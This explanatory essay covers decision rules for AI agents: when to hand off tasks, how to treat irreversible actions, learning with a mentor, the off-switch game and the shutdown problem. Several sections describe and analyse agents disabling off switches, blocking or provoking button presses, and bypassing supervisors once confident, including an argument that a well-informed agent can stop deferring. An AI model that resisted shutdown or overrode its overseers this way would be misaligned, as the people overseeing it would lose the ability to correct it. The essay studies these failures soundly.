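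But suppose the agent is only 60% sure that she is at work, and that if she is, she has a 50% chance of responding in any given hour. Silence is then evidence that she is away. With each silent hour, the chance of a response in the next hour falls just as the chance of a successful search did, from 30% to 21%, 14% and 7.9%. After three silent hours, waiting another hour is expected to save only 0.79, less than its cost, so the agent should take the task back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real people often answer several questions in one session and then leave, which would make silence informative in a similar way.

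This plan has an expected loss of 27, compared with 30 for migrating immediately. Handing off is worthwhile here only because the agent can take the task back. If it couldn't, and an absent engineer responded only after 24 hours, handing off would have an expected loss of 30.8. If the agent does take the task back, it must tell the engineer, or she may start a second migration when she returns.

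## Irreversible actions: the value of delay and of asking first

An agent can't undo a migration that has overwritten the only copy of the customer records, unlike the handoff to the silent engineer in the last example. Taking an irreversible action now also removes the chance to decide later with better information. The action's expected payoff doesn't include that loss, so an irreversible action needs a higher expected payoff than a reversible one to justify taking it now.

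### What delay is worth

Suppose an irreversible action yields +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the agent will learn which next period. Acting now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. An agent that waits will act only if the outcome will be +10, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus any loss from the delay. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so it is better whenever the loss from delay is less than 4, even though acting now has a positive expected value.

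With a probability p of the good outcome and a delay cost of d, acting now is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − d. The agent should act now only if

p > 1 − (d ÷ 10).

If delay reduces the payoff by 1, the threshold for acting now is 0.9, compared with 0.5 if the agent had to act now or never. The formula is the same as the one for handing off to a perfect engineer, with the loss from delay in place of her fee, because the information that arrives next period would resolve the uncertainty just as she would.

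The case for waiting weakens as the action becomes easier to undo. If the agent could reverse a bad action next period and limit the loss to 3, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 3 = 4.8, and waiting would be better only if the loss from delay were less than 1.2.

The same reasoning applies to the migration example, which didn't specify the loss from delay. Suppose the software's maker will publish a compatibility list tomorrow that settles whether the agent's plan is right. The agent should wait for the list if the loss from delay is less than 14, the value of perfect information calculated at the start.

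### From wilderness to investment

Economists first worked this out for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness area that a planner can develop at any time but can never restore. They showed that preservation has an extra value if the planner may later learn how much the wilderness is worth, even if the planner cares only about average benefits and not about risk. This extra value became known as quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older "option value" that does depend on disliking risk. In the +10/−10 example, waiting is worth 6 if the agent will get the news and 2 if it will learn nothing, so the quasi-option value is 4. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

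McDonald and Siegel applied the idea to firms in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986). In their model, a project's value and its cost both fluctuate at random. For reasonable figures, they found that a firm may do best to wait until the project is worth twice its cost, rather than invest as soon as the value exceeds the cost, as a simple comparison would suggest. Dixit and Pindyck generalised this in a 1994 book. According to *Metis AI* (2026), they argued that making an irreversible commitment is equivalent to exercising a financial option if the outcome is uncertain and the decision maker can choose when to commit.

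*Metis AI* concludes that maximising expected value biases AI systems towards irreversible actions, which is true of an agent that compares only acting now with never acting. But if the agent's options include deciding next period, as they always do in backward induction, it reaches the right answer by maximising expected value alone (see the calculation above).

### When delay doesn't pay

Delay has this value only if new information may arrive. Suppose the agent in the +10/−10 example learns the truth next period with probability s, and otherwise acts on its original belief. Waiting is then worth 2 + 4s − d. At s = 0.25, the agent should wait only if the loss from delay, d, is less than 1, and at s = 0 it should never wait. An agent can learn some facts only by acting, such as how the new database performs with real customers. If it needs such a fact, it gains nothing by waiting and would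 do better to move a few records that it can easily move back.

The opportunity may also disappear before the next period. If the probability of this is e, waiting is worth 6 × (1 − e) − d. Even if d is zero, the agent should act now when e is above 2/3.

Inaction can be irreversible too. A government can relax pollution controls later, but if it delays them it may lose an ecosystem that it can't restore, so keeping options open favours acting early. Suppose the old database has a security hole, and each period there is a 10% chance that thieves copy the records, causing a loss of 50. Delay then adds an expected loss of 5 per period, and an agent facing the +10/−10 gamble should act now.

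### Making actions easier to undo

An agent can sometimes change how reversible its task is. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them when the user changes the instructions mid-task. In a database migration, reading a table changes nothing, and renaming a column can be exactly reversed. Charging a customer can't be exactly reversed, but a refund can compensate for it. Deleting the only copy of a record has no remedy.

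*Revisable by Design* argues that a better model or prompt can't make such actions easier to undo, because that depends on the tools. This is true of actions the agent has already taken, but a better planner can still put the steps in a better order, and the paper itself recommends postponing irreversible ones. For example, an agent can copy, convert and check all the records before it deletes the old tables, so that it takes the irreversible step when it knows the most.

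Keeping an option open usually costs something. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) weighs this cost against the expected gain for an agent that can keep a route back to an original source and decide later whether to consult it. The route is worth keeping if the expected gain from using it, counting only the cases where the agent would choose to use it, exceeds the cost of keeping it. Suppose storing the old database for a month costs 1, and there is a 10% chance of a request that needs it, in which case restoring it would cost 5 and save 40. The expected net value of keeping it is 0.1 × (40 − 5) − 1 = 2.5.

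### Learning when mistakes are permanent

So far the agent has known the probabilities. An agent that has to learn them usually does so by trial and error, and most mathematical guarantees for learning agents depend on the agent trying every action. These guarantees limit regret, the total payoff the agent loses compared with a good policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation). If total regret grows more slowly than the number of decisions, the average loss per decision tends to zero, and early mistakes no longer matter.

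This works only if the agent can recover from every mistake. Some proofs assume that the agent goes back to its starting point at regular intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state of its environment to any other. If neither holds, the agent may enter a region that it can't leave. Researchers call such an environment multichain, and *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) points out that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain.

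*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. Nothing tells the agent which is which, so it can only guess, and after a wrong guess it has nothing left to learn. Some researchers avoid the problem by judging an agent only on how well it does from its current situation. By that standard, an agent stuck with the low reward performs perfectly, because all its remaining actions are equally bad.

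### A mentor and the chance of catastrophe

An agent can escape this trap if it can learn about an action without trying it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor, their term for whoever is handed a single decision. In each round, the agent sees an input describing its situation and either chooses an action or asks. If it asks, it learns what the mentor would do and does that.

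The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A small average loss is no longer enough, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each migration has only a 37% chance of avoiding it across 1,000 migrations.

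Regret in this model is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. As the number of rounds T grows, Plaut and colleagues want two quantities to approach zero: the total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help. The agent never observes its payoffs, because in reality it would see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its feedback comes from the mentor.

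To learn anything from the mentor's answers, the agent has to carry them over to new inputs. The model assumes that if the agent faces input x and copies what the mentor would do at another input x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalisation. If L is 0.2 and two databases are 0.05 apart on some scale, following the engineer's advice for one of them on the other adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

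### Why a mentor isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with local generalisation, any agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds has worst-case regret approaching 1. This means that in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof divides the inputs, which range from 0 to 1, into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. The other is slightly risky in the middle of the section and becomes harmless towards the edges, so local generalisation holds. Which action is safe in one section doesn't depend on the other sections, so asking about one gives no information about the next.

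Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent can only guess in the at least 9,000 sections that remain unexplored, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes there. Each mistake adds only 0.0025 percentage points of risk on average, but together they reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000. The example depends on an intermediate number of sections. If there were only a few, the agent could ask about all of them. If there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would add so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

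### How the agent decides to ask

The mentor in this proof can follow any pattern. The agent can do much better if it knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues prove that if this class is simple enough to learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero.

The result uses two measures of simplicity. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary, choosing inputs one at a time, can force on the best possible learner. If it is finite, the result holds for any sequence of inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class allows every possible pattern of two actions. Suppose the engineer approves direct migration for every database below a certain size, and the agent doesn't know the cutoff. This class has a VC dimension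 of 1, because no cutoff would lead her to approve a large database and refuse a smaller one. Its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick another size from the range in which the cutoff may still lie and force another mistake. For such classes, the result holds only if the inputs are somewhat random, so that an adversary can't choose them precisely.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy on a finite list that approximates the class. When the mentor answers a question, the agent can lower the weights of the policies that would have chosen differently. For a new input, the agent draws a policy at random according to the weights. It then compares the input with the unfamiliar inputs it has asked about before where the mentor took the action this policy proposes. If the nearest of them is more than a set distance from the new input, the agent asks. Otherwise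 it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, because it would otherwise never discover mistakes on familiar inputs.

For example, if the agent's policy selects migrating a database directly, the agent can do so without asking only if it has already asked about a similar database and the engineer migrated that one directly. If she did all the similar migrations in stages, the agent asks.

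Learning from the answers limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how bad each one can be. The total added risk is at most

number of mistakes × L × set distance.

With 200 mistakes, L = 1 and a distance of 0.0001, that is 2%. A shorter distance makes each mistake less harmful but leads to more questions. Plaut and colleagues shrink the distance as the number of rounds grows, at a rate that makes both the risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks approach zero.

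Unlike the cost threshold for handing off, the familiarity test can be applied without knowing the cost of an error or the probability that the plan is right. As the cost of an error grows without limit, the cost threshold approaches 1, and the agent should hand off everything it isn't certain about. Under the familiarity test, the agent would ask about an unfamiliar database even if it were 99% sure its plan was right, but it could stop asking once the mentor's earlier answers covered its situation.

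### Irreversible environments

The 2024 model covers only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs. The follow-up adds ordinary rewards and lets each action change which states come next, with no resets. Regret is now the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned by starting from the same place and making every decision herself. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is nearly as large as possible.

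They prove that total regret and the number of questions can both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even with infinitely many possible states. Earlier guarantees of this kind, from Maillard and colleagues and from Kosoy (both 2019), required a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. In practice, an agent may never see exactly the same state twice.

The algorithm again follows a learned policy in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones. What's new is a proof that a method which reliably avoids catastrophe also earns a high reward. The agent never sees its payoffs, so its behaviour has to satisfy the safety guarantee under every definition of catastrophe that fits local generalisation. Drifting into states that the mentor would rarely reach can count as a catastrophe, so the agent can't rely on doing nothing, even though that would avoid most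 catastrophes. To satisfy the guarantee under every definition, it must end up in nearly the same states as the mentor, with nearly the same rewards.

Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. If each round's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the method's safety regret summed over T rounds is at most R, then the total loss of reward is at most (T + 1) × R. With R = 0.01 and 1,000 rounds, the agent loses at most about 10 units of reward out of a possible 1,000.

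### What the guarantees assume

The mentor's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state. She answers every question at once and never tires, unlike the recipients in the models of fatigue and busy supervisors above. She may make mistakes, and the agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as she does, so if she would eventually destroy a database, the agent may too. Kosoy's agent can surpass its mentor, provided that the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

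The assumption about similarity is harder to satisfy. Two databases may match in size and layout even though a forgotten program writes to one of them every night. Local generalisation fails unless the description places the two far apart. The agent doesn't have to know the right description, but it must be able to measure exactly how far a new state is from earlier ones. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. They also note that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without local generalisation, even for a simple class of policies and fairly random inputs.

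The agent may also need an enormous number of rounds before it can work mostly alone. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features that describe a state. With one feature, this factor reaches 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. With ten features, it takes 10^22 rounds. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from a set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

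### Other ways to decide when to ask

Researchers have looked for tests that don't rely on distance. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an algorithm that learns to detect irreversible states, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, so that the robot calls a person only when it needs one. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the agent falls back on a known safe policy when its model of the environment is too uncertain.

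*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a Bayesian agent that considers a vast range of possible environments and returns control to a mentor when its uncertainty makes its own plan look risky. The paper proves that the agent's regret against the best of its mentors grows more slowly than time, and that the agent's own policy won't trigger any event with a simple description until a mentor has done so. If "delete the backups" is simple enough, the agent won't be the first to do it, but the guarantee lapses once a mentor has deleted them, even for a good reason. The agent is theoretical, and the paper leaves versions that a computer could run to future work.

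*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) instead limits how often the agent acts alone in cases where support would have helped, and the user chooses the limit. If the limit is 10% and there are 100 such cases, the agent may act alone in ten of them. All ten count equally, so the limit holds even if one of them destroys the customer records. The method therefore suits errors that a company can repair.

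### No mentor at all

If nobody is available to ask, the agent can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Following the policy earns at most 1 per round but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0. The policy is known to be beneficial in one familiar situation, and its payoff changes only gradually as situations become less similar to that one. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have earned, so abstaining lacks the benefit of delay in the two-period case.

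Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always tries the policy in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Caution can't solve every case either. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, a single trial may do more harm than all later rounds could make up for, but an agent that never tries the policy may miss a gain in every round.

The algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. Inside, it divides the space into small cells and follows the policy in each one until the results show harm there. The boundary widens slowly with the planned number of rounds, from a distance of 6.9 for 1,000 rounds to 13.8 for a million. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round approaches zero.

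The agent does make harmful mistakes inside the boundary, but each is small compared with what it can earn over all the rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model can be repaired over a long enough horizon. A company can't recover lost customer records by running more migrations, so the model of inescapable states fits such a loss better. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* offers learning methods for that setting that don't need a mentor, but the agent must know in advance which states each action can lead to. A migration agent would have to know which commands are irreversible, but not how good or bad their results would be.

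## Deferring when the agent is unsure what people want

Most of the rules so far assume that the agent knows which outcomes are good. But the migration agent can't learn from any test run whether the company wants to keep the records of former customers. If the agent proposes to delete them permanently, the manager's decision can settle the question, because she decides based on what she wants.

### The off-switch game

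*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a person and an agent that tries to maximise the person's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The agent moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the agent off. Deferring is a hand-off in which the person only approves or vetoes.

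Suppose the deletion has the same payoffs as the irreversible action above, +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the manager knows which payoff it will have. Acting is again worth 2. Deferring is worth 6, because a rational manager approves a good deletion and vetoes a bad one. This is the same as the value of waiting for the news when delay doesn't reduce the payoffs.

The general argument is short. If U is the action's value to the person, the three options are worth

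- E[U] for acting,
- 0 for switching off, and
- E[max(U, 0)] for deferring to a rational person.

max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so deferring is never worse on average than either alternative. This is Good's theorem on free evidence, with the person's decision as the evidence.

Deferring is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the probability that it is good is p, the gain over the agent's best alternative is the smaller of 10p and 10 × (1 − p). At p = 0.99 the gain is only 0.1, and at p = 1 it is zero. An agent that is certain the action is good has nothing to learn from the person, and if there is any chance that she would wrongly veto it, the agent does better by acting without asking her.

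Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose building agents that are uncertain about their own objective. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* compares this to telling an AI to maximise whatever is written in a sealed envelope. If the AI guesses "paperclips" and its owner says that is wrong, it has a reason to stop making them.

Waiting helps only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning rather than the manager might switch the agent off, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so waiting can't be better than both.

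### A person who makes mistakes

Suppose the manager decides wrongly with probability e, whether the deletion is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. For any belief p above 0.5, the agent should defer while e is below 1 − p, meaning that the manager is less likely to be wrong than the agent would be if it acted. This is the threshold for a fallible recipient who charges nothing.

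A constant error rate is unrealistic, because people notice large mistakes more easily than small ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more erratic decisions. At β = 5, she errs 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

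σ² × (average sensitivity of approval to U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess).

The first term is what the agent gains because the person's decisions track U, and this gain grows with the agent's uncertainty. The second is what the agent would lose if the person overruled it at random. A car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool is fairly certain of its task, and its passenger has poor judgement, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* drops the assumptions about the shape of the agent's beliefs and the person's errors, and shows that the agent's choice always depends on just five statistics.

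A designer can't get useful deference simply by making the agent more uncertain. Suppose 90% of proposed deletions are good and the manager errs 30% of the time. An agent that correctly estimates the 90% acts on its own and averages 8, while an agent built to believe that only 60% are good defers to the manager and averages 6. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when the agent had more actions to choose from.

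### Disobeying an imperfect person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider a person who gives an agent a series of orders. An agent that always obeys can do no better than the person's judgement allows. The paper proves that an agent that infers her preferences from all her orders, and acts on those preferences, does at least as well as the obedient agent on average in every round. This is the best possible agent, and it obeys every order only if the person never errs.

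For example, suppose the company wants old records either kept or deleted, the agent initially considers both equally likely, and each of the manager's orders is right 80% of the time. Her first five orders are to keep a table and the sixth is to delete one. The odds are then 256 to 1 that the company wants the records kept, so the sixth order is almost certainly a mistake.

But perhaps the sixth table lists people who asked the company to erase their data. In that case the manager was right, and the agent disobeyed because its model didn't account for such requests. In simulations, agents whose models lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed too rarely, and could do worse than an agent that always obeyed. Agents whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore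 recommend erring towards a more complex model of what people want.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the agent's model of a person's preferences is missing features. The agent obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model could explain each one. Suppose the agent thinks the manager cares only about speed, and she picks the middle one of three evenly spaced speeds. Someone who likes speed would pick the fastest and someone who dislikes it the slowest, so she must care about something else. If there are too many orders its model can't explain, the agent keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues want agents to eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

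### A mistaken model of what people want

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an agent can lose its reason to obey when it is uncertain about some things and wrong about others. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. There is a 0.1 probability that a programmer has reversed a sign in the agent's reward function, so that the agent calculates the risky action's value as 2 or +54.

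The faulty agent prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases it causes a loss of 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the agent isn't worth using, however the person gives orders. An option to shut down doesn't help if the agent decides whether to use it, because the faulty agent will still choose the risky action.

If the programmers instead hard-code the agent to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it disobeys. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The fix fails again if the agent can avoid situations where the command works.

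The defence of the off-switch game is that its theorem assumes a correct model of the person. Carey accepts the theorem but argues that a shutdown button is meant for cases in which the other safeguards, including that model, have failed. The test for missing features may not detect an error in the model. Suppose an agent records both archiving and deleting a table as "remove table". It will predict the manager's orders perfectly during the test and then delete every table she wanted archived. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even when the rest of the program is wrong.

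### When the agent has finished learning

The reason to defer also shrinks as the agent learns. The table shows this for a manager who errs 5% of the time.

| Belief that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect manager | Defer to one who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Above 0.95, the agent does better by bypassing her. This is the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned all it can about what people want treats its remaining uncertainty as fixed, maximises the average value across the possibilities that remain, and has no reason to let anyone correct it.

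The problem can arise before the agent has finished learning. Suppose an agent with a belief of 0.6 could find out what the company wants by reading its archives, which would lower its payoff by 0.2, but the manager might switch it off first. Disabling the switch, reading the archives and then deciding is worth 5.8, compared with 5.5 for deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has this limitation, because the person in it is the only source of information about the objective. *The Veto Variable (2026)* therefore gives three conditions for deference: the agent's uncertainty is calibrated, the person's decisions are informative, and the agent has no other source of information.

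One reply is that an agent that has really learned what people want can stop deferring without doing harm. In the last row of the table, an accurate agent that bypasses the manager gets 0.4 more for the company. On this view, accepting the objection means requiring an agent to keep deferring to people it correctly believes are mistaken.

This reply works only if the agent learns the right thing. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already described an agent that is uncertain how to maximise people's "internal satisfaction". It would study which drugs satisfy people most, and would resist being switched off by programmers who wanted it to stop drugging people. The programmers' protest wouldn't change its objective, because the mistake lies in how it turns evidence into goals. Fully updated deference is therefore most dangerous when, as in Carey's objection, the agent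 becomes certain of something false.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round (2026)* proves that watching a person may leave the agent unsure of her goal even if she always acts optimally. Suppose a manager who wants old records kept always copies the archive, and one who doesn't care copies it half the time. If the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 that its manager wants the records kept, seeing her copy the archive raises that belief to only 2/3. But lasting uncertainty is a reason to defer only if the person's veto would reveal more than her behaviour already has. A discussion on the LessWrong forum, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, makes the same point, that uncertainty about utility matters only while there is something left to learn.

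### When each side knows something different

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that without this assumption, an agent may do better by bypassing its supervisor, even if the agent has the right goal and the supervisor is perfectly rational.

In one of their examples, an agent has code to delete some files. The person knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the code is the old or new type. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

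| Operating system | Running old code | Running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person can't tell whether its code is old or new. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she vetoes it. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves it. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average. The best plan is for the agent to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. When the agent asks, the person knows the code is new, and she approves it only on version 2.0. This plan is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 on average.

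Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and never deferring is optimal in the reverse case. Full communication can create the first situation. If the agent could tell the person which code it has, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

Partial improvements in what the person knows or what the agent can communicate can backfire by making the agent defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the person knows only the first digit of her version number. When she knows the full number, under the best plan the agent runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which giving the agent one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost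 never deferring.

More information never lowers the payoff in these games if both sides play optimally, so less deference isn't necessarily worse for the person. However, the model's payoff may leave out some of what she cares about. Garber and colleagues assume a single round and free answers, and they don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

### Building deference in

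In all these models, the agent defers because it expects deferring to lead to a better result. A designer can instead try to make an agent accept correction regardless of the result it expects. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, repairs or reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control when it creates other agents.

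They tested this idea on an agent with a shutdown button, which should

1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. not prevent anyone from pressing it,
3. not cause anyone to press it,
4. create only agents that also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise do its normal job.

Simply rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't achieve this. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for doing its normal job and 4 for shutting down, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. If blocking the button reduces its reward by 1, the agent expects 9 from blocking it and 7 from leaving it alone, so it has a reason to block it. If the reward for shutting down is 20 instead, the agent has a reason to alarm the programmers so that they press the button.

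Utility indifference, a technique from Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same payoff whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then has no reason to spend effort making a press more or less likely. But it also won't make even a slight effort to keep the button working. If the migration agent writes a helper program and adding a stop command would take an extra second, it will leave the command out.

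The technique also rewards what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. But the agent evaluates its plans as if the button will stay unpressed. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button implies heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. Soares and colleagues conclude that no known proposal met all five requirements.

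Shutdown is also hard to define, because an agent that stops halfway through a database migration may leave both databases unusable. *Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* restates the problem relative to particular circumstances. It also drops the third requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to shut it down.

Two papers from 2025 report progress on the formal problem. *Corrigibility Transformation (2025)* presents a method that can transform any goal. The off-switch result, by contrast, requires an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility, and how to build such an agent is an unsolved problem. The transformed goal meets every requirement on the list except the fourth, which the paper addresses with an extension.

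*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents (2025)* ranks a small set of goals so that no amount of a lower one can outweigh a higher one. It proves that this ranking guarantees corrigibility in a one-round adaptation of Garber and colleagues' game. The safety goals cover truthfulness, reversible actions and a working off switch. In the file example, an agent that always asks gets a payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. If it also truthfully reports which code it has, it gets 2, so built-in deference needn't lower the payoff when the agent can explain what it knows.

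### What each kind of deference costs

An agent that defers only because it is uncertain can adjust for how reliable the person is, but its decision also depends on its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose a good deletion is worth 10, a bad one −10, and no deletion 0. Suppose also that 60% of proposed deletions are good, the agent believes 99% are, and the manager misjudges 5% of them. The agent expects 9.8 from acting and 9.4 from deferring, so it acts and gets 2 on average. An agent required to defer would average 5.5, even with the same false belief.

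Built-in deference loses more value when the person is unreliable. If the manager errs half the time, always deferring yields 1 on average, while an agent with an accurate belief of 0.6 would act and average 2. Built-in deference also protects only against mistakes that the person would catch, and only if the programmers implemented it correctly.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities (2025)* argues for an agent that defers on ordinary decisions because it is uncertain what people want, and that also gives shutdown commands strict priority over all its other tasks. *The Oversight Game (2025)* does not require the agent to be uncertain about preferences or to try to learn them. It examines when an agent should use a person's limited capacity for oversight, which raises the problem of the busy supervisor again.

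## Rules for unknown probabilities

Backward induction needs the probability of every test result, and the search rule in Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) needs the probability of every payoff. An agent doing an unfamiliar task may know neither. Some rules work without these probabilities, and for several of them mathematicians have calculated how much the agent loses by not knowing them.

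### The secretary problem

Suppose the agent interviews ten consultants, one after another, for the database migration, and its goal is to hire the best of the ten. It can rank the ones it has interviewed but doesn't know how good consultants are in general, and it must hire or reject each one at the end of the interview. This is the secretary problem, which first appeared in print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in February 1960.

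An agent that wants to hire the best of ten applicants should only hire someone better than everyone before her, because nobody else can be the best. Early in the sequence, being the best so far is weak evidence of being the best overall, since the first applicant is always the best so far. The best rule is therefore to skip the first k applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before her.

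To find k, suppose there are n applicants and the best one is in place i, which has probability 1/n. If i is k or less, the agent skips her. Otherwise it hires her unless it has already hired someone else. It hasn't done so if the best of the i − 1 earlier applicants was among the k it skipped, which has probability k/(i − 1). Adding this up over all places after k gives the chance of hiring the best applicant:

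P(k) = (k/n) × [1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

With ten applicants, skipping the first three gives a 0.3 × 1.329 = 0.399 probability of hiring the best one. Skipping two gives 0.366 and skipping four gives 0.398, so skipping three is best by a small margin. Hiring at random gives 0.1.

When n is large and x is the share of applicants skipped, the sum in brackets is close to log(1/x), so the chance of success is about x × log(1/x). This is highest where its slope, log(1/x) − 1, is zero, which happens at x = 1/e, or about 0.37. The chance of success there is also 1/e. The agent should skip about 37% of the applicants and will hire the best one about 37% of the time, whether there are a hundred applicants or a million.

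The rule uses no probabilities of quality, but it requires applicants to come in random order. If a website sends the highest-rated consultants first, the best one is always among those the agent skips. The agent also has to know how many will apply. If it expects ten and only five come, its chance of hiring the best one is 0.35, compared with 0.43 if it had known. If only three come, it hires nobody. An agent that doesn't know the number but knows how applications are spread over time can skip everyone who applies before the date by which 37% should have arrived. F. Thomas Bruss proved in 1984 that this rule has at least a 1/e chance of success, however many people apply.

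The agent also cannot go back to an earlier applicant. If it could, and interviews cost nothing, it would interview all ten and choose the best.

Finally, hiring the second-best consultant counts for no more than hiring the worst. An agent that cares about the quality of whoever it hires should start accepting sooner. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent learns only whether each applicant is the best so far, and it must hire the last applicant if it has rejected all the others. It should skip the first two of ten applicants, or the first nine of a hundred.

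### Measuring payoffs against a prophet

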